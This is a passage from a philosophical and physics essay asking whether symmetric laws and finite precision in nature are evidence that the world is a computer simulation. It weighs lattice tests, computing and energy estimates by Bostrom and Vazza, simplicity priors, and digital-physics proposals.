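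### The simulations that the data exclude

The data rule out a simulation that computes our world moment by moment on a regular grid without tuned constants. This holds however fine the grid is, because the violations Collins and colleagues calculated do not shrink as the spacing does. If the simulators tuned the constants or used the Euclidean method, the gamma-ray burst still rules out a cubic grid with a spacing above about 6 × 10⁻²⁹ metres, provided light obeys the grid's relation between energy and momentum.

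The symmetries we observe don't rule out a simulation that uses a tuned grid with a finer spacing, scattered points, or a method no physicist has thought of. They also don't rule out an observer-centred simulation, in which the simulators decide what our instruments show.

The grids that remain possible need a lot of computation, though. Going from 6 × 10⁻²⁹ metres down to the Planck length multiplies the number of grid points in a given region of space and time by about 10²⁶. By the formula that Beane and colleagues use, it multiplies the computation by about 10³⁹. Someone who wanted to save computing power would have used the coarsest grid that worked, and every improved test of Lorentz invariance increases the computation that grid would need. The tests therefore count most heavily against simulators who limit precision to save computing power, as the argument from finite precision assumes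 they do.

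## What the argument assumes about the simulators' resources

A finer grid takes more computing, but this would matter only to simulators with limited resources. The argument's first premise is that their resources are limited, with no indication of how limited. The argument works only if the simulators have enough computing power to compute the fundamental laws for a whole universe, yet still little enough to want a shorter law or fewer digits.

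### Unbounded, observer-centred and physics-level simulators

Simulators with unlimited memory and time could run a patchwork of laws as easily as a uniform one, and could store every quantity to as many digits as they liked. They might choose symmetric laws for their beauty, but they might also enjoy a world full of exceptions, or run every possible program to see what happens. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions whether we are entitled to any prior views about simulators' aims. He thinks most programs that generate simulated people would give them much poorer and more chaotic experiences than his own. Unless we guess at the simulators' tastes, we have no reason to expect symmetry or finite precision if their resources are unlimited.

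Simulators with limited computing power who care mainly about people would simulate minds in detail and approximate the rest. They might simulate quarks accurately in a particle physics laboratory but use an average density for the middle of the Earth. Their approximations would vary from place to place, and making laws hold exactly everywhere would take extra computation. The simulated world might still appear to have symmetric laws. If the simulators are re-creating their own ancestors, they would copy the physics their ancestors saw, and our laws would be symmetric because the laws of some unsimulated world are. In that case symmetry cannot help us tell a simulated world from an unsimulated one.

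Only simulators who have a budget and nevertheless compute the fundamental laws everywhere fit the argument:

| Simulators | Method | What the inhabitants should find |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | Anything | Nothing in particular |
| Bounded, observer-centred | Minds in detail, surroundings as needed | Shortcuts and uneven detail, unless the simulators hide them |
| Bounded, physics-level | One law applied everywhere | Short uniform laws and no more precision than the budget allows |

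### Bostrom's estimates

Bostrom's estimates favour observer-centred simulations. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) puts the computing power of a human brain at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The lower figure scales up from a piece of nervous tissue in the eye that engineers had already imitated, and the higher ones come from the number of connections between nerve cells and how often the cells fire. The senses deliver only about 10⁸ bits per second, so supplying a simulated brain with sensory input adds almost nothing to the computing power required.

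He estimates that simulating all of human history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. That is slightly low. If 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each, they have lived about 1.6 × 10²⁰ seconds in total, which makes 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations. The difference hardly matters, because a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second, according to an estimate he cites. It could simulate the mental history of humankind in a small fraction of a second.

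Bostrom calls simulating the whole universe at the quantum level "obviously infeasible" unless somebody discovers radically new physics. He proposes that simulators leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in highly compressed form, and invent what an electron microscope shows when somebody looks. They would track the beliefs in every simulated brain, so they would know when a person was about to make an observation. If an error occurred, they could edit the witnesses' memories or go back a few seconds and rerun the scene. This answers part of Hossenfelder's objection that simulators would have to predict what every scientist is going to test, because they would only need to keep up with the scientists and could correct mistakes afterwards.

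Bostrom mentions one exception. People build devices, such as ordinary computers, that use unobserved microscopic events to produce results they can check. The simulators would have to keep track of these devices down to the individual logic elements. In 2003 he could reasonably say that this was no problem, since all our computing power was negligible compared with theirs.

### Why quantum mechanics is an odd choice for a thrifty simulator

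Describing a row of 300 quantum particles, each with two states, can take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe, while a row of 300 coins takes only 300 bits. Quantum theory assigns a number, called an amplitude, to every possible arrangement of the particles. Two particles have four arrangements, three have eight, and each additional particle doubles the number of arrangements. The probabilities alone are not enough to predict how the row changes, because amplitudes can be negative or complex, and they reinforce or cancel one another as the particles interact.

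If the particles are independent, a couple of numbers can describe each one. Interactions generally entangle them, so describing each particle separately doesn't capture their joint state. Describing 50 particles in a general state takes a list of about 10¹⁵ entries, which fills some 18 million gigabytes, and even a small protein contains more than 300 atoms.

An ordinary computer would need up to 2 to the power of 10¹²² numbers to describe the 10¹²² qubits of the observable universe. Simulators with computers like ours who wanted to save memory would therefore do better to give their world classical laws. This is awkward for the argument, because the best evidence that a region holds finite information comes from quantum mechanics. A defender who cites the finite number of qubits as a sign of economy also has to account for the memory an ordinary computer would need to describe them.

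One reply is that the simulators have quantum computers, which can store the state of n particles in about n qubits, so simulating quantum laws would take no extra resources. But this assumes that the simulators' world is also quantum mechanical, and so that its laws resemble ours.

Another reply is that a classical machine can save memory by taking more time. It can calculate the probability of a result by adding up the contributions of all the ways to reach it, one at a time, without storing the full list. The number of contributions grows exponentially, so this method suits simulators who are short of memory but have, as Aaronson suggested, a trillion years to compute each of our seconds.

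The simulators could instead approximate, treating nearly everything classically and tracking quantum amplitudes only for the few experiments that depend on them. Classical physics describes large, warm objects very well because they interact constantly with their surroundings. This observer-centred shortcut implies that quantum mechanics should fail in systems with too many entangled particles.

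### What Ringel and Kovrizhin proved

In 2017 newspapers reported that physicists had found proof that we do not live in a simulation. Their source was *Quantized gravitational responses, the sign problem, and quantum complexity* (Ringel and Kovrizhin, 2017), a paper about one method of calculation, quantum Monte Carlo. The method turns a quantum system into a classical one with an extra dimension and samples its configurations in proportion to their weights. If some weights are negative or complex, the method fails for the same reason as in simulations of the weak force.

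Sometimes a change of variables makes the weights positive. Ringel and Kovrizhin showed that for certain materials, no change of variables that mixes only nearby particles can do this. In these materials, disturbances travel along each edge in one direction only and carry heat with them. If all the weights were positive, the operator that generates them would contain only real numbers. Every state would then have a partner on the same edge with the same energy and the opposite momentum, so any clockwise wave would come with an anticlockwise one. These materials have no such partner waves, so the weights cannot all be positive.

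The result concerns one method and one class of changes. Ringel and Kovrizhin leave aside non-local versions of the method and describe the broader task of ruling out every classical simulation as "rather ill-defined". Aaronson disagreed, saying that complexity theory defines the task precisely but that it is extremely hard. He pointed out in 2017 that an unconditional proof would also settle whether P differs from PSPACE, an open question about what computers can do with limited time as opposed to limited memory. He also stressed that the paper makes no claim about whether we live in a simulation. Bostrom added that simulators could fake the outward behaviour of such a material without computing it faithfully.

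### Quantum computers as a test

Faking becomes harder when people build machines whose results depend on many entangled particles. A quantum computer is a more demanding case of Bostrom's exception, because a classical simulation cannot follow it by tracking one bit per component. In a comment below his post, Aaronson suggested that one could see building large quantum computers as a test of whether we live in a classical simulation that handles quantum mechanics only roughly and as needed. He expected the test to refute the idea.

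In December 2024, Google announced that Willow, a 105-qubit chip, had completed in under five minutes a sampling task that it estimated would take a leading supercomputer 10²⁵ years. Taken at face value, that estimate implies about 3 × 10⁵⁰ operations, which would take Bostrom's planet-sized computer about ten years and is more than 10¹⁴ times his estimate for all of human thought. A planet-sized machine would have far more memory than a present-day supercomputer, which could greatly reduce the number of operations. Still, simulating our quantum computers without faking their results would no longer take a negligible amount of computation for a simulator with classical hardware.

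Nobody can directly check the chip's output on the hardest task, because checking it is as hard as producing it. Google instead estimated its quality from simpler tasks that ordinary computers can still do. A simulator could therefore supply plausible random numbers.

Factoring a large number is a better test, since anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. By the usual estimate, a classical computer needs about 5 × 10³³ operations to factor a number of 2,048 binary digits, which the planet-sized machine could do in far less than a microsecond. For 15,360 binary digits the estimate is about 10⁷⁷ operations, which would take the same machine about 10²⁷ years. The test would need a number whose factors nobody had ever known, because if somebody had made it by multiplying two primes, the simulators could read the primes off that person's computer.

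Success would count against simulators who have classical machines of that size and no others. It would not count against simulators with quantum computers.

### Vazza's energy bill

The astrophysicist Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, asked instead how much energy a simulation would take, whatever the hardware, if the simulators lived in a universe like ours. He used Bekenstein's original limit to find how many bits a system could contain. He then applied a rule from thermodynamics that erasing a bit releases at least a certain amount of heat, which is smaller the colder the computer. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space, it is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. His three cases come out as follows:

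| What the simulation covers | Finest detail | Bits | Least energy to encode them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable universe | Planck length | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules |
| Earth | Planck length | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵² joules |
| Earth, coarse | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ joules |

The observable universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷¹ joules, which is too little energy to load a copy of it. To load the Earth in full detail, the simulators would have to convert the mass of more than 100,000 suns into energy, and Vazza thinks they would have to use roughly the same amount again at each time step.

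Vazza set the detail of the coarse Earth by the most energetic neutrinos yet detected. Neutrinos are particles that pass through matter almost unhindered, and in his view a world that contains them must have details as fine as their wavelength. Loading this version takes as much energy as the Sun emits in about two minutes, which an advanced civilisation might manage. Running it is the obstacle, because the fastest neutrinos cross one unit of detail in 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so each simulated second needs more than 10³¹ steps. Vazza assumed the fastest computer that physics seems to allow, a black hole, and calculated that one simulated second would take at least 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds. That is about 1.3 million years, although he writes 14 million by mistake, and a less favourable assumption about the black hole's temperature gives 100 million. Even at the faster rate, one simulated hour would take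 longer than the Earth has existed.

Vazza's figures for full detail are upper limits on the information a region could contain, and real matter falls far below them. If the Earth had the same entropy per kilogram as water, its total entropy would be roughly 2 × 10⁵¹ bits. That is enough to specify the exact state of its matter, and it is more than 23 powers of ten below the figure in his table. Vazza concedes that fewer bits might be enough but doubts that the saving could amount to several powers of ten. The energy he assigns to each time step is also uncertain, because a computer that never erases anything would not need it. He replies that some logical operations require erasure, but a machine can carry out any of them without erasure if it keeps enough of the input. Correcting errors does require erasure.

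None of this makes the simulators the argument needs plausible, because running time is a problem even for Vazza's coarse simulation of Earth. Simulating one second of Earth's history this way takes about 4 × 10⁸² operations on single bits. By Bostrom's higher estimate, the same computing could simulate all of human history about 10⁴⁶ times, so a physics-level simulation would be an odd choice for anyone with limited computing power.

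If simulators want observers, nearly all simulated observers will be in simulations that take little computation, where we have no reason to expect uniform laws computed to a fixed precision. This undermines the plan of taking a starting probability from the number of simulated observers and then raising it because we find symmetric laws and a precision limit. Bostrom makes the same comparison in reply to Vazza. He says that even if the simulators' physics allowed complete simulations, we would probably not be in one, because the same computing resources would run vastly more simplified ones.

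### Edge and Brown's commentary

Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal and under the same title. In an accompanying essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they accept his calculations but say he refuted a claim nobody in the debate makes. They argue that Bostrom's simulators need to produce convincing experience and have to simulate physics only when somebody looks for it. They cite research according to which people act on only about 10 bits per second of what their senses take in. *Vazza overstates constraints on simulation* (2025) had already objected that his assumptions exaggerate the energy required. Another reply, the preprint *Astrophysical Constraints … from a Biological Point of View*, proposes a simulation that computes only when an event concerns an observer.

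Vazza anticipated this. He admits that physics cannot rule out a simulation of only your brain, with everything else a detailed hallucination. But he thinks that several people who share a consistent world need a common model of it, and that once they do experiments, the model quickly grows into something like his coarse simulation of Earth. Edge and Brown reply that he claims the model would grow this way but doesn't show it.

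Vazza's critics are right about his main example. A neutrino telescope in the Antarctic ice records flashes of light, and the simulators could generate flashes with the right statistics without simulating any neutrino's path through the planet. Vazza's argument is stronger for experiments in which unobserved microscopic events add up to a result that people can check, as in a quantum computer. The computation needed to simulate a shared world depends on how many such experiments its inhabitants do.

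Vazza (2026) replied on Mastodon in April 2026 that he stood by his paper and had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test. Bostrom's version may well survive, then, but only because what we observe need not reflect what the machine computes. Anyone who defends the hypothesis this way gives up the idea that our laws were chosen because they are easy to run.

### Must the simulators' physics resemble ours?

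Vazza's limits apply to simulators whose universe works like ours. He also generated a million hypothetical universes at random, varying constants such as the speed of light and the strength of gravity over 20 powers of ten. He then looked for those in which a simulator could run the coarse Earth simulation in real time on a modest power supply. Some combinations worked, but all differed enormously from ours. He thinks we can say nothing about universes with entirely different laws. As an example, he writes that conscious beings inside the video game Pac-Man would measure energy in "Power Pellets" and never suspect a third dimension.

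Even if the simulators' universe had the same laws as ours, it would have to be larger. Aaronson points out that a computer has to fit inside its own universe, so a simulated universe should need fewer bits and operations than the one that contains it. If somebody is computing all that we see, they live in a bigger universe and are not our descendants. *We are probably not Sims* also concludes that the two universes must differ substantially in size and information content. In an early draft of *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2001) wrote that the physics of the simulators' universe "may or may not resemble" the physics we observe.

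The argument from symmetry and finite precision has a problem whether or not the simulators' physics is like ours. If it is, simulating even one planet at the level of physics seems out of reach, and they would have to take shortcuts. If it isn't, we have no idea what resources their computing takes, and no reason to think they need to save them.

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, found a related tension in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom infers that simulated people could be very numerous from scientific evidence about the limits of computers, so he needs that evidence to be good. He then asks us to estimate our chance of being simulated from the proportion of simulated people alone. That is reasonable only if nothing we observe favours either answer, so that even seeing our hands is no evidence that we have physical hands. Yet we seem to know at least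 as much about our hands as about computers the size of planets. Birch calls this selective scepticism.

Bostrom replies that the argument holds whether or not we are simulated. If we are not, our evidence about computers is sound and one of his three alternatives follows. If we are, then simulations are possible. Birch considers a version of this reply and finds that it leaves the probability that we are simulated undetermined, because the simulators might have needed a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate one person. He compares our situation to hearing a report that 60 per cent of people carry a harmless piece of DNA, when only non-carriers can rely on being told the true figure. In a town of 100 people where the figure is right, all 40 non-carriers hear it. If only 6 of the 60 carriers also hear it, a person who hears "60 per cent" has a 6 in 46 chance of being a carrier, or 13 per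 cent.

How much this weakens Bostrom's argument depends on whether simulated people see the same evidence as unsimulated people. They would see the same evidence in a faithful re-creation of the simulators' own past, so his reasoning holds up fairly well in that case. They might see different evidence if the simulators invented the physics of the simulated world.

The argument from symmetry is more vulnerable than Bostrom's to doubts about the simulators' computing power. Its first premise infers that their computing power is finite because ours is. But if we are simulated, our computers are part of the simulation, and Birch notes that the simulators' computers may use other materials and obey other laws. He considers the defence that a computer must be at least as powerful as any machine it simulates, so our computers set a lower bound on the power of theirs. This helps Bostrom, who needs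 the simulators to have a lot of computing power, but the argument from symmetry also needs an upper bound, which we cannot get from any computer we build or study.

### Carroll and the coarsest simulations

We can't infer from our own computers that a simulated world would use few resources, but perhaps we can infer it from the number of observers. In *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016), the physicist Sean Carroll sets out an argument to this effect that he heard from a young audience member at a conference in Banff. Simulated civilisations can run simulations too, but each level has less computing power than the one above it, so its simulations must have lower resolution. At some level the inhabitants can no longer simulate anybody. Suppose that every civilisation above that level runs 1,000 simulations. With three levels of simulation, there are 1,000 simulated civilisations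 at the top level, a million at the next and a billion at the bottom, so 99.9 per cent are at the bottom. A typical observer would therefore live in a world too coarse to support simulations. But the argument began from the observation that simulations seem easy to make, so Carroll concludes that one of the premises must be false.

He doubts two of them. He questions whether simulating a civilisation is easy, and he sees almost no justification for assuming that we are typical observers when we know particular things about our own situation.

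Bostrom accepts most of the conclusion but denies that it is a contradiction. Simulators could stop a simulated civilisation when it begins to use too much computing power, so most civilisations would be simulated and never simulate anyone. His premise is that some mature civilisations can run simulations, and the simulators may be able to do so even if we cannot.

The counting is also less secure because all the levels run on the computer at the top. Simulations inside a simulated world draw on the same supply of operations as that world. Simulating a civilisation with a planet-sized computer would take at least 10⁴² operations per simulated second, enough for a million human histories at Bostrom's higher estimate of the operations each requires. Simulators trying to save computation would therefore stop at one level. Most observers would then be in worlds that never simulate anyone, but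 those worlds need not be the coarsest possible.

If Carroll's counting is right, we should find that our world has barely enough detail for creatures like us. In a physics-level simulation, that would mean a coarse grid or crude rounding. Tests of Lorentz invariance have found neither, even at scales many powers of ten smaller than anything that matters for life.

### Faizal and colleagues on a universe beyond algorithms

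Everyone discussed so far has assumed that a large enough computer could run our world. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) deny this in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, and call the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

Faizal and colleagues treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system, which is a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving consequences. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic, some true statements in its language cannot be proved within it. Alfred Tarski showed that such a system cannot define truth for its own statements, and Gregory Chaitin showed that it can never prove that the shortest description of any particular string of digits is longer than a certain limit. Faizal and colleagues infer that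 an algorithm could not derive some physical truths, for example about the exact states of black holes. They add a "Meta-Theory of Everything", in which a non-algorithmic rule certifies the truths that cannot be derived from the axioms. Any simulation is an algorithm, so no simulation could reproduce a universe that rests on this rule.

In an independent comment, *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) objects that they confuse proving things about a system with running it. The Game of Life has a few simple rules, and any computer can apply them tick after tick. On an endless board, no program can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, but applying the rules doesn't require that answer. To show that no computer could run our universe, one would have to show that how it changes from one moment to the next depends on the answer to some undecidable question.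 Redden notes that there is no evidence of this.

This objection seems decisive. Faizal and colleagues cite theorems about physics, such as one that no algorithm can determine, for every possible material, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. But that theorem concerns idealised materials of infinite size, and a large enough computer can calculate the answer for any finite piece. If a region of space holds only finite information, such a computer could also answer any question about what the region will do by a given date. Faizal and colleagues reach their conclusion by assuming that nature contains the non-algorithmic rule, which is the point in dispute.

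*Evidence For Simulation* suggests that even if nature contains such a rule, simulators whose own physics gave them access to uncomputable processes could still compute our world.

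## Other explanations of symmetry and finite detail

If unsimulated worlds usually have symmetric laws and finite detail too, these features would not be evidence that we live in a simulation, even if simulators had exactly the right amount of computing power. The argument's fourth premise is that unsimulated worlds don't usually have these features. To test it, we need some idea of what unsimulated worlds are like.

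### Simple laws without a designer

The computer scientist Schmidhuber points out in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that 250 is a correct next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, because the formula n⁵ − 5n⁴ − 15n³ + 125n² − 224n + 120 gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and 250 as n goes from 1 to 5. Most people would say 10, because "count up in twos" is a simpler rule.

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a formula. Suppose a computer can run any program, and a coin toss chooses each bit of the program. A program of k bits then has probability 2⁻ᵏ, so each extra bit halves the probability. Each program must mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. This keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. If the rule for 10 takes 10 bits and the rule for 250 takes 60, then 10 is 2⁵⁰ (about a thousand trillion) times as probable as 250.

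Schmidhuber applies this weighting to whole universes by treating a universe's history as a string of bits. In the row of a million cells, a shared rule was almost impossible if every cell drew its own 8-bit rule at random. But if the instruction "read one rule and use it everywhere" takes 10 bits and "read a separate rule for each cell" takes 12, a world with a shared rule needs 18 bits and a patchwork needs 8,000,012. Under this weighting, any particular uniform world is therefore far more probable than any particular patchwork.

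But there are only 256 uniform worlds and 2 to the power of 8 million patchworks. Together, the uniform worlds have a weight of 256 × 2⁻¹⁸ = 2⁻¹⁰, and the patchworks have 2⁻¹². The uniform worlds therefore have four times the weight of the patchworks, or 80 per cent of the total. If simulators were certain to choose a shared rule, the likelihood ratio would be 1/0.8, or 1.25. Schmidhuber proves something similar for a more general class of programs. However high the threshold for complexity, the worlds above it keep some of the total probability, so he considers Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, "only partially justified".

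A commenter on *Evidence For Simulation* expected unsimulated worlds to be simpler and objected that the post had Occam's razor backwards. The post's writer, who counts short laws as very weak evidence for simulators, replied that probability must fall to zero as descriptions get longer, but that nothing determines how fast.

The row of cells illustrates the disagreement between the writer and the commenter, which is about the total probability of the complex worlds. There are so many long programs that no particular complex world can be probable, but their combined probability could be large or small. If uniform worlds have only 10 per cent of the weight and simulators always choose them, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the writer is right. If uniform worlds have 80 per cent of the weight and simulators choose them only 60 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.75 and the commenter is right.

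A defender of the signature can also question whether Solomonoff's weighting should apply to worlds at all. It is a rule for making predictions, and we trust it because simple theories have done well in our world. If simulators chose our laws, they caused that success, and it is no guide to unsimulated worlds. The weights also depend on the programming language. In a language where the patchwork instruction was 10 bits shorter than the uniform one, the ratio could reach 1,025. These are fair objections, but they don't give the defender a number either, because drawing every cell's rule at random is just as much of a guess.

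A simulated world takes more bits to describe, because the program must first produce the simulators' world and then specify where in it our simulation is. If this takes 100 extra bits, the simulated version is about 10³⁰ times less probable. The penalty is much smaller if the simulators evolved under laws that have a short description, because the simulators then don't have to be specified separately. Many copies of the simulation would also offset the bits needed to locate one. All of this affects the prior probability of simulators, not the likelihood ratio.

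Solomonoff's weighting does not favour finite precision. A program that prints the digits of √2 for ever is short, and slightly shorter than one that stops after a hundred digits. The weighting does penalise a world whose starting state contains endless patternless digits, because no finite program can produce them.

### Worlds that are quick to compute

Schmidhuber prefers a different weighting, the speed prior. In *The New AI*, a later paper, he says it is based on the fastest way of describing something instead of the shortest. It also chooses programs by tossing coins, but limits how long they can run. A coin is tossed until it comes up heads, and if this takes i tosses, the program is allowed 2ⁱ steps. Each time the program asks for another bit, a coin toss supplies it and the allowance is halved. Doubling the running time therefore makes a world about half as probable, just as adding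 a bit does.

The two weightings can disagree about which of two worlds is more probable:

| World | Program length | Running time | Weight by length alone | Rough weight by length and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short but slow | 100 bits | 2⁶⁰ steps | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁶⁰ |
| Longer but fast | 130 bits | 2²⁰ steps | 2⁻¹³⁰ | 2⁻¹⁵⁰ |

The slow world is about a billion times as probable as the fast one if only length counts, but about a thousandth as probable if time counts too.

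The speed prior predicts both features in the argument. It favours short laws, and it also favours limited detail because storing and updating more digits takes more steps. But Schmidhuber adopts it because somebody may be computing us. He imagines a "Great Programmer" with large but limited resources who runs all possible universes in the most efficient order, perhaps while searching for something else and perhaps unaware that we exist. Without such a programmer, it is hard to see why speed should matter. If our world were quick to compute, that would therefore be better evidence for the defender than short laws are. An unsimulated world might well have short laws, but its being quick to compute as well would need some other explanation.

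Schmidhuber draws several predictions from the speed prior. The universe should have at most a 2⁻ⁿ chance of lasting 2ⁿ times as long as it has so far, unless its early history was unusually slow to compute. Nothing should be truly random, because true randomness has no short program. A quick formula should determine when each neutron decays, like the formulas that produce "random" numbers in a computer game, and the decays of widely separated neutrons might be related. He thought physicists had found no such pattern because nobody had looked systematically.

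*Evidence For Simulation* likewise treats a formula behind quantum randomness as the most compelling evidence we could find. A commenter there objected that Bell's theorem makes such a formula unlikely. The theorem, which experiments on entangled particles have tested, rules out most theories in which each particle carries the answers to future measurements. Schmidhuber allows for this by saying the pattern may connect distant places directly.

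The discovery would not necessarily point to simulators, because Solomonoff's weighting also favours formulas over true randomness, since a short formula replaces an endless list of coin tosses. The two weightings differ more sharply over quantum mechanics, which is short to state but, as far as anyone knows, takes exponentially long to compute on an ordinary machine. Our world seems to be short to describe but slow to compute. The LessWrong commenter who compared designed worlds with ones that simply exist thought so too.

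### Worlds that can contain observers

Even if most unsimulated worlds were chaotic, the ones with observers might be orderly, and only worlds with observers are ever observed. Suppose that 90 per cent of unsimulated worlds have erratic laws and 10 per cent have regular ones, and that observers appear in one in a million of the erratic worlds and one in ten of the regular ones. Then 99.99 per cent of the worlds with observers are regular. Schmidhuber's general rule is to remove the worlds that do not contain you and leave the relative weights of the others unchanged.

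Life seems to need regular laws. Natural selection can improve an eye only if light behaves the same way from one generation to the next. A memory is useful only if the future resembles the past, and it lasts only if the brain holding it follows stable rules. The laws also have to stay much the same over great distances, because the Sun moves around the galaxy at about 230 kilometres per second and has carried the Earth nearly three million light years since life began. The Earth also turns once a day, so if chemistry depended strongly on direction, every animal would notice the change over the course of a day.

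In the comments on *Is this evidence for the Simulation hypothesis?*, one person said that life requires stability. Another replied that small changes often do have large effects, and that empty space is stable but contains no life. Observers therefore need laws that are regular enough for learning but still allow complicated things to happen. This excludes both a random patchwork of laws and a world where nothing much happens.

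Selection may also explain some of the finite detail. Atoms can have only certain energies, which is why all carbon atoms are alike and why a gene can keep its structure for thousands of years. If electrons could have any energy, as in classical physics, atoms would not be stable. But life does not obviously require a limit near the Planck length, which is some 25 powers of ten smaller than an atom.

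A defender can answer that simulators who want to watch observers would also choose regular laws. That is true of a physics-level simulation, where observers have to evolve, and it makes the likelihood ratio for roughly regular laws about 1. In an observer-centred simulation, the simulators compute the minds directly, so the laws don't have to support life. Gravity could change direction from day to day, for example. If a fair share of such simulators would choose irregular laws, regular laws are slightly more probable outside a simulation than inside one.

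### The part of the world that compresses

Physicists search for regularities, call the ones they find laws, and treat the rest as the circumstances in which the laws operate. This selection might make the world look more orderly than it is. The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a fish expert who catches fish with a two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long.

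Wigner (1960), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, described how narrow the physicist's interest is. Two stones dropped together from the same height land together, whether in Pisa or elsewhere, in Galileo's century or ours, in rain or sunshine. The law doesn't specify where the stones are, who dropped them or why. Physicists treat such details as "initial conditions", which may be arbitrarily irregular. The laws of our world are short and its state is enormous, so this division already puts nearly everything that does not compress outside the laws.

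But Wigner did not think that the division made the laws less surprising. Astronomy (2019) quotes him as saying that "it is not at all natural that 'laws of nature' exist". He also held that physics would be impossible without some symmetry under changes of place and time, because an experiment in one laboratory would then not help predict the results in another. On this view, physicists can exist only in worlds whose laws have at least roughly these symmetries.

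A search for patterns will always find some, even in coin tosses. Suppose 1,024 rules together predict every possible sequence of ten tosses. One of them must fit the first ten tosses, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of also getting the next ten right. If the laws of physics were only the result of such a search, they should fail on new data in the same way.

Wigner gives examples of laws that held far beyond the evidence they were based on. Newton could check his law of gravity to only about 4 per cent, and it later turned out to be accurate to better than a ten-thousandth of a per cent. Physicists worked out the rules of quantum mechanics from simple cases such as hydrogen, and when others applied them to helium, the result agreed with experiment to one part in ten million. The way scientists select laws therefore explains why they are short, but not why there are short laws that keep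 working.

Wigner was careful about what this success proves. He compared the physicist to a man with a bunch of keys who has to open several doors, always finds the right key on the first or second try, and begins to doubt whether each door has only one key. Some theories that physicists know to be false, such as Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, also give very accurate results. Schmidhuber gives a reason to think the world may be more compressible than it looks. The second billion binary digits of π seem random, although a very short program produces them. Similarly, someone who saw only 7, 19, 54 and 57 from a list of the numbers 1 to 100 would have trouble spotting the pattern.

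The simulation hypothesis moves Wigner's puzzle to another world without solving it. A defender can say that the laws keep working because someone programmed them, but a computer is reliable only if its parts do the same thing tomorrow as they did today. The simulators' world must therefore have regular laws too, at least where the computer is. If that world is not simulated, regular laws exist without simulators, and if it is, the same argument applies to the world above it.

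The way we study the world may also make its detail look finite. Every measurement gives finitely many digits, and physicists write their theories with finitely many symbols, so their records would be finite even if the world's detail were endless. This explains finite precision only in its weakest sense. It doesn't explain the limit on how much information a region can hold, which comes from the theory of black holes and would apply even if no one measured anything.

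### Finite worlds that nobody runs

Some people think that the world has finite detail because it is a computation without a programmer. Konrad Zuse, the German engineer who built one of the first programmable computers, proposed this in 1967 and developed it in a book called *Rechnender Raum* ("Calculating Space"). In Zuse's view, space is something like a three-dimensional grid of cells, and particles are patterns that travel through it. The universe computes its own next state and needs no separate machine to run it.

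Edward Fredkin, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted such a world to have the conservation laws of physics. The Fredkin gate takes three bits and swaps the last two if the first is 1. Using it a second time undoes the swap, so it never loses information, and it never changes how many of the bits are 1. Machines made of these gates can compute anything an ordinary computer can. Fredkin thought that the universe might be a reversible grid of this kind. According to a commenter on *Evidence For Simulation*, he suggested that it runs in a place with different physics, which he called "Other". The commenter thought this much more likely than humanoid programmers.

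Stephen Wolfram, who argued in 2002 that very simple programs can produce very complex behaviour, has since replaced the grid with a network. In this model, space is a collection of points and the links between them, and a rule repeatedly replaces one small pattern of links with another. The number of dimensions depends on how fast the number of points within r links of a given point grows with r. If it grows like r³, the network behaves like three-dimensional space. Wolfram's group argues that something like special relativity emerges when the order of the replacements doesn't affect which events cause which.

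The physicist Gerard 't Hooft has tried to derive quantum mechanics from a machine with definite states. His simplest example is a wheel that advances one tooth at every tick. Its motion is completely determined, but described in the mathematics of quantum theory, it has evenly spaced energy levels, like those of a vibrating atom. Bell's theorem is an obstacle to extending this to entangled particles. 't Hooft avoids it by denying that experimenters' choices of what to measure are independent of the particles they measure. Most physicists are unwilling to give up that independence.

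These proposals predict that the world is discrete and follows a short rule. None has produced a confirmed new prediction, and those that use grids have the same difficulties with relativity as a simulator's grid, unless relativity's symmetry emerges at low energies. But even an unsuccessful proposal counts against the fourth premise, since it does not require a simulator. A defender of the premise can reply that such worlds may be possible but rare. To answer that, we would need to know what share of unsimulated worlds are computations, and Zuse's successors do not claim to know.

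The LessWrong post *The simulation argument, as I understand it* goes further and asks whether anything has to run a computation at all. It suggests that if we knew the true laws and the early state of the universe, we would in some sense already have a universe as real as a simulated one, and that we might then be "just a mathematical construct". Tegmark similarly holds that every consistent mathematical structure exists, with equal weight. Schmidhuber objects that infinitely many structures cannot all have the same non-zero probability, because the total would be infinite. He also observes that a very short program can run every computable universe in turn, whereas most individual universes need very long programs. If something like this program exists, nobody had to choose our laws.

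### Numbers that are not finished yet

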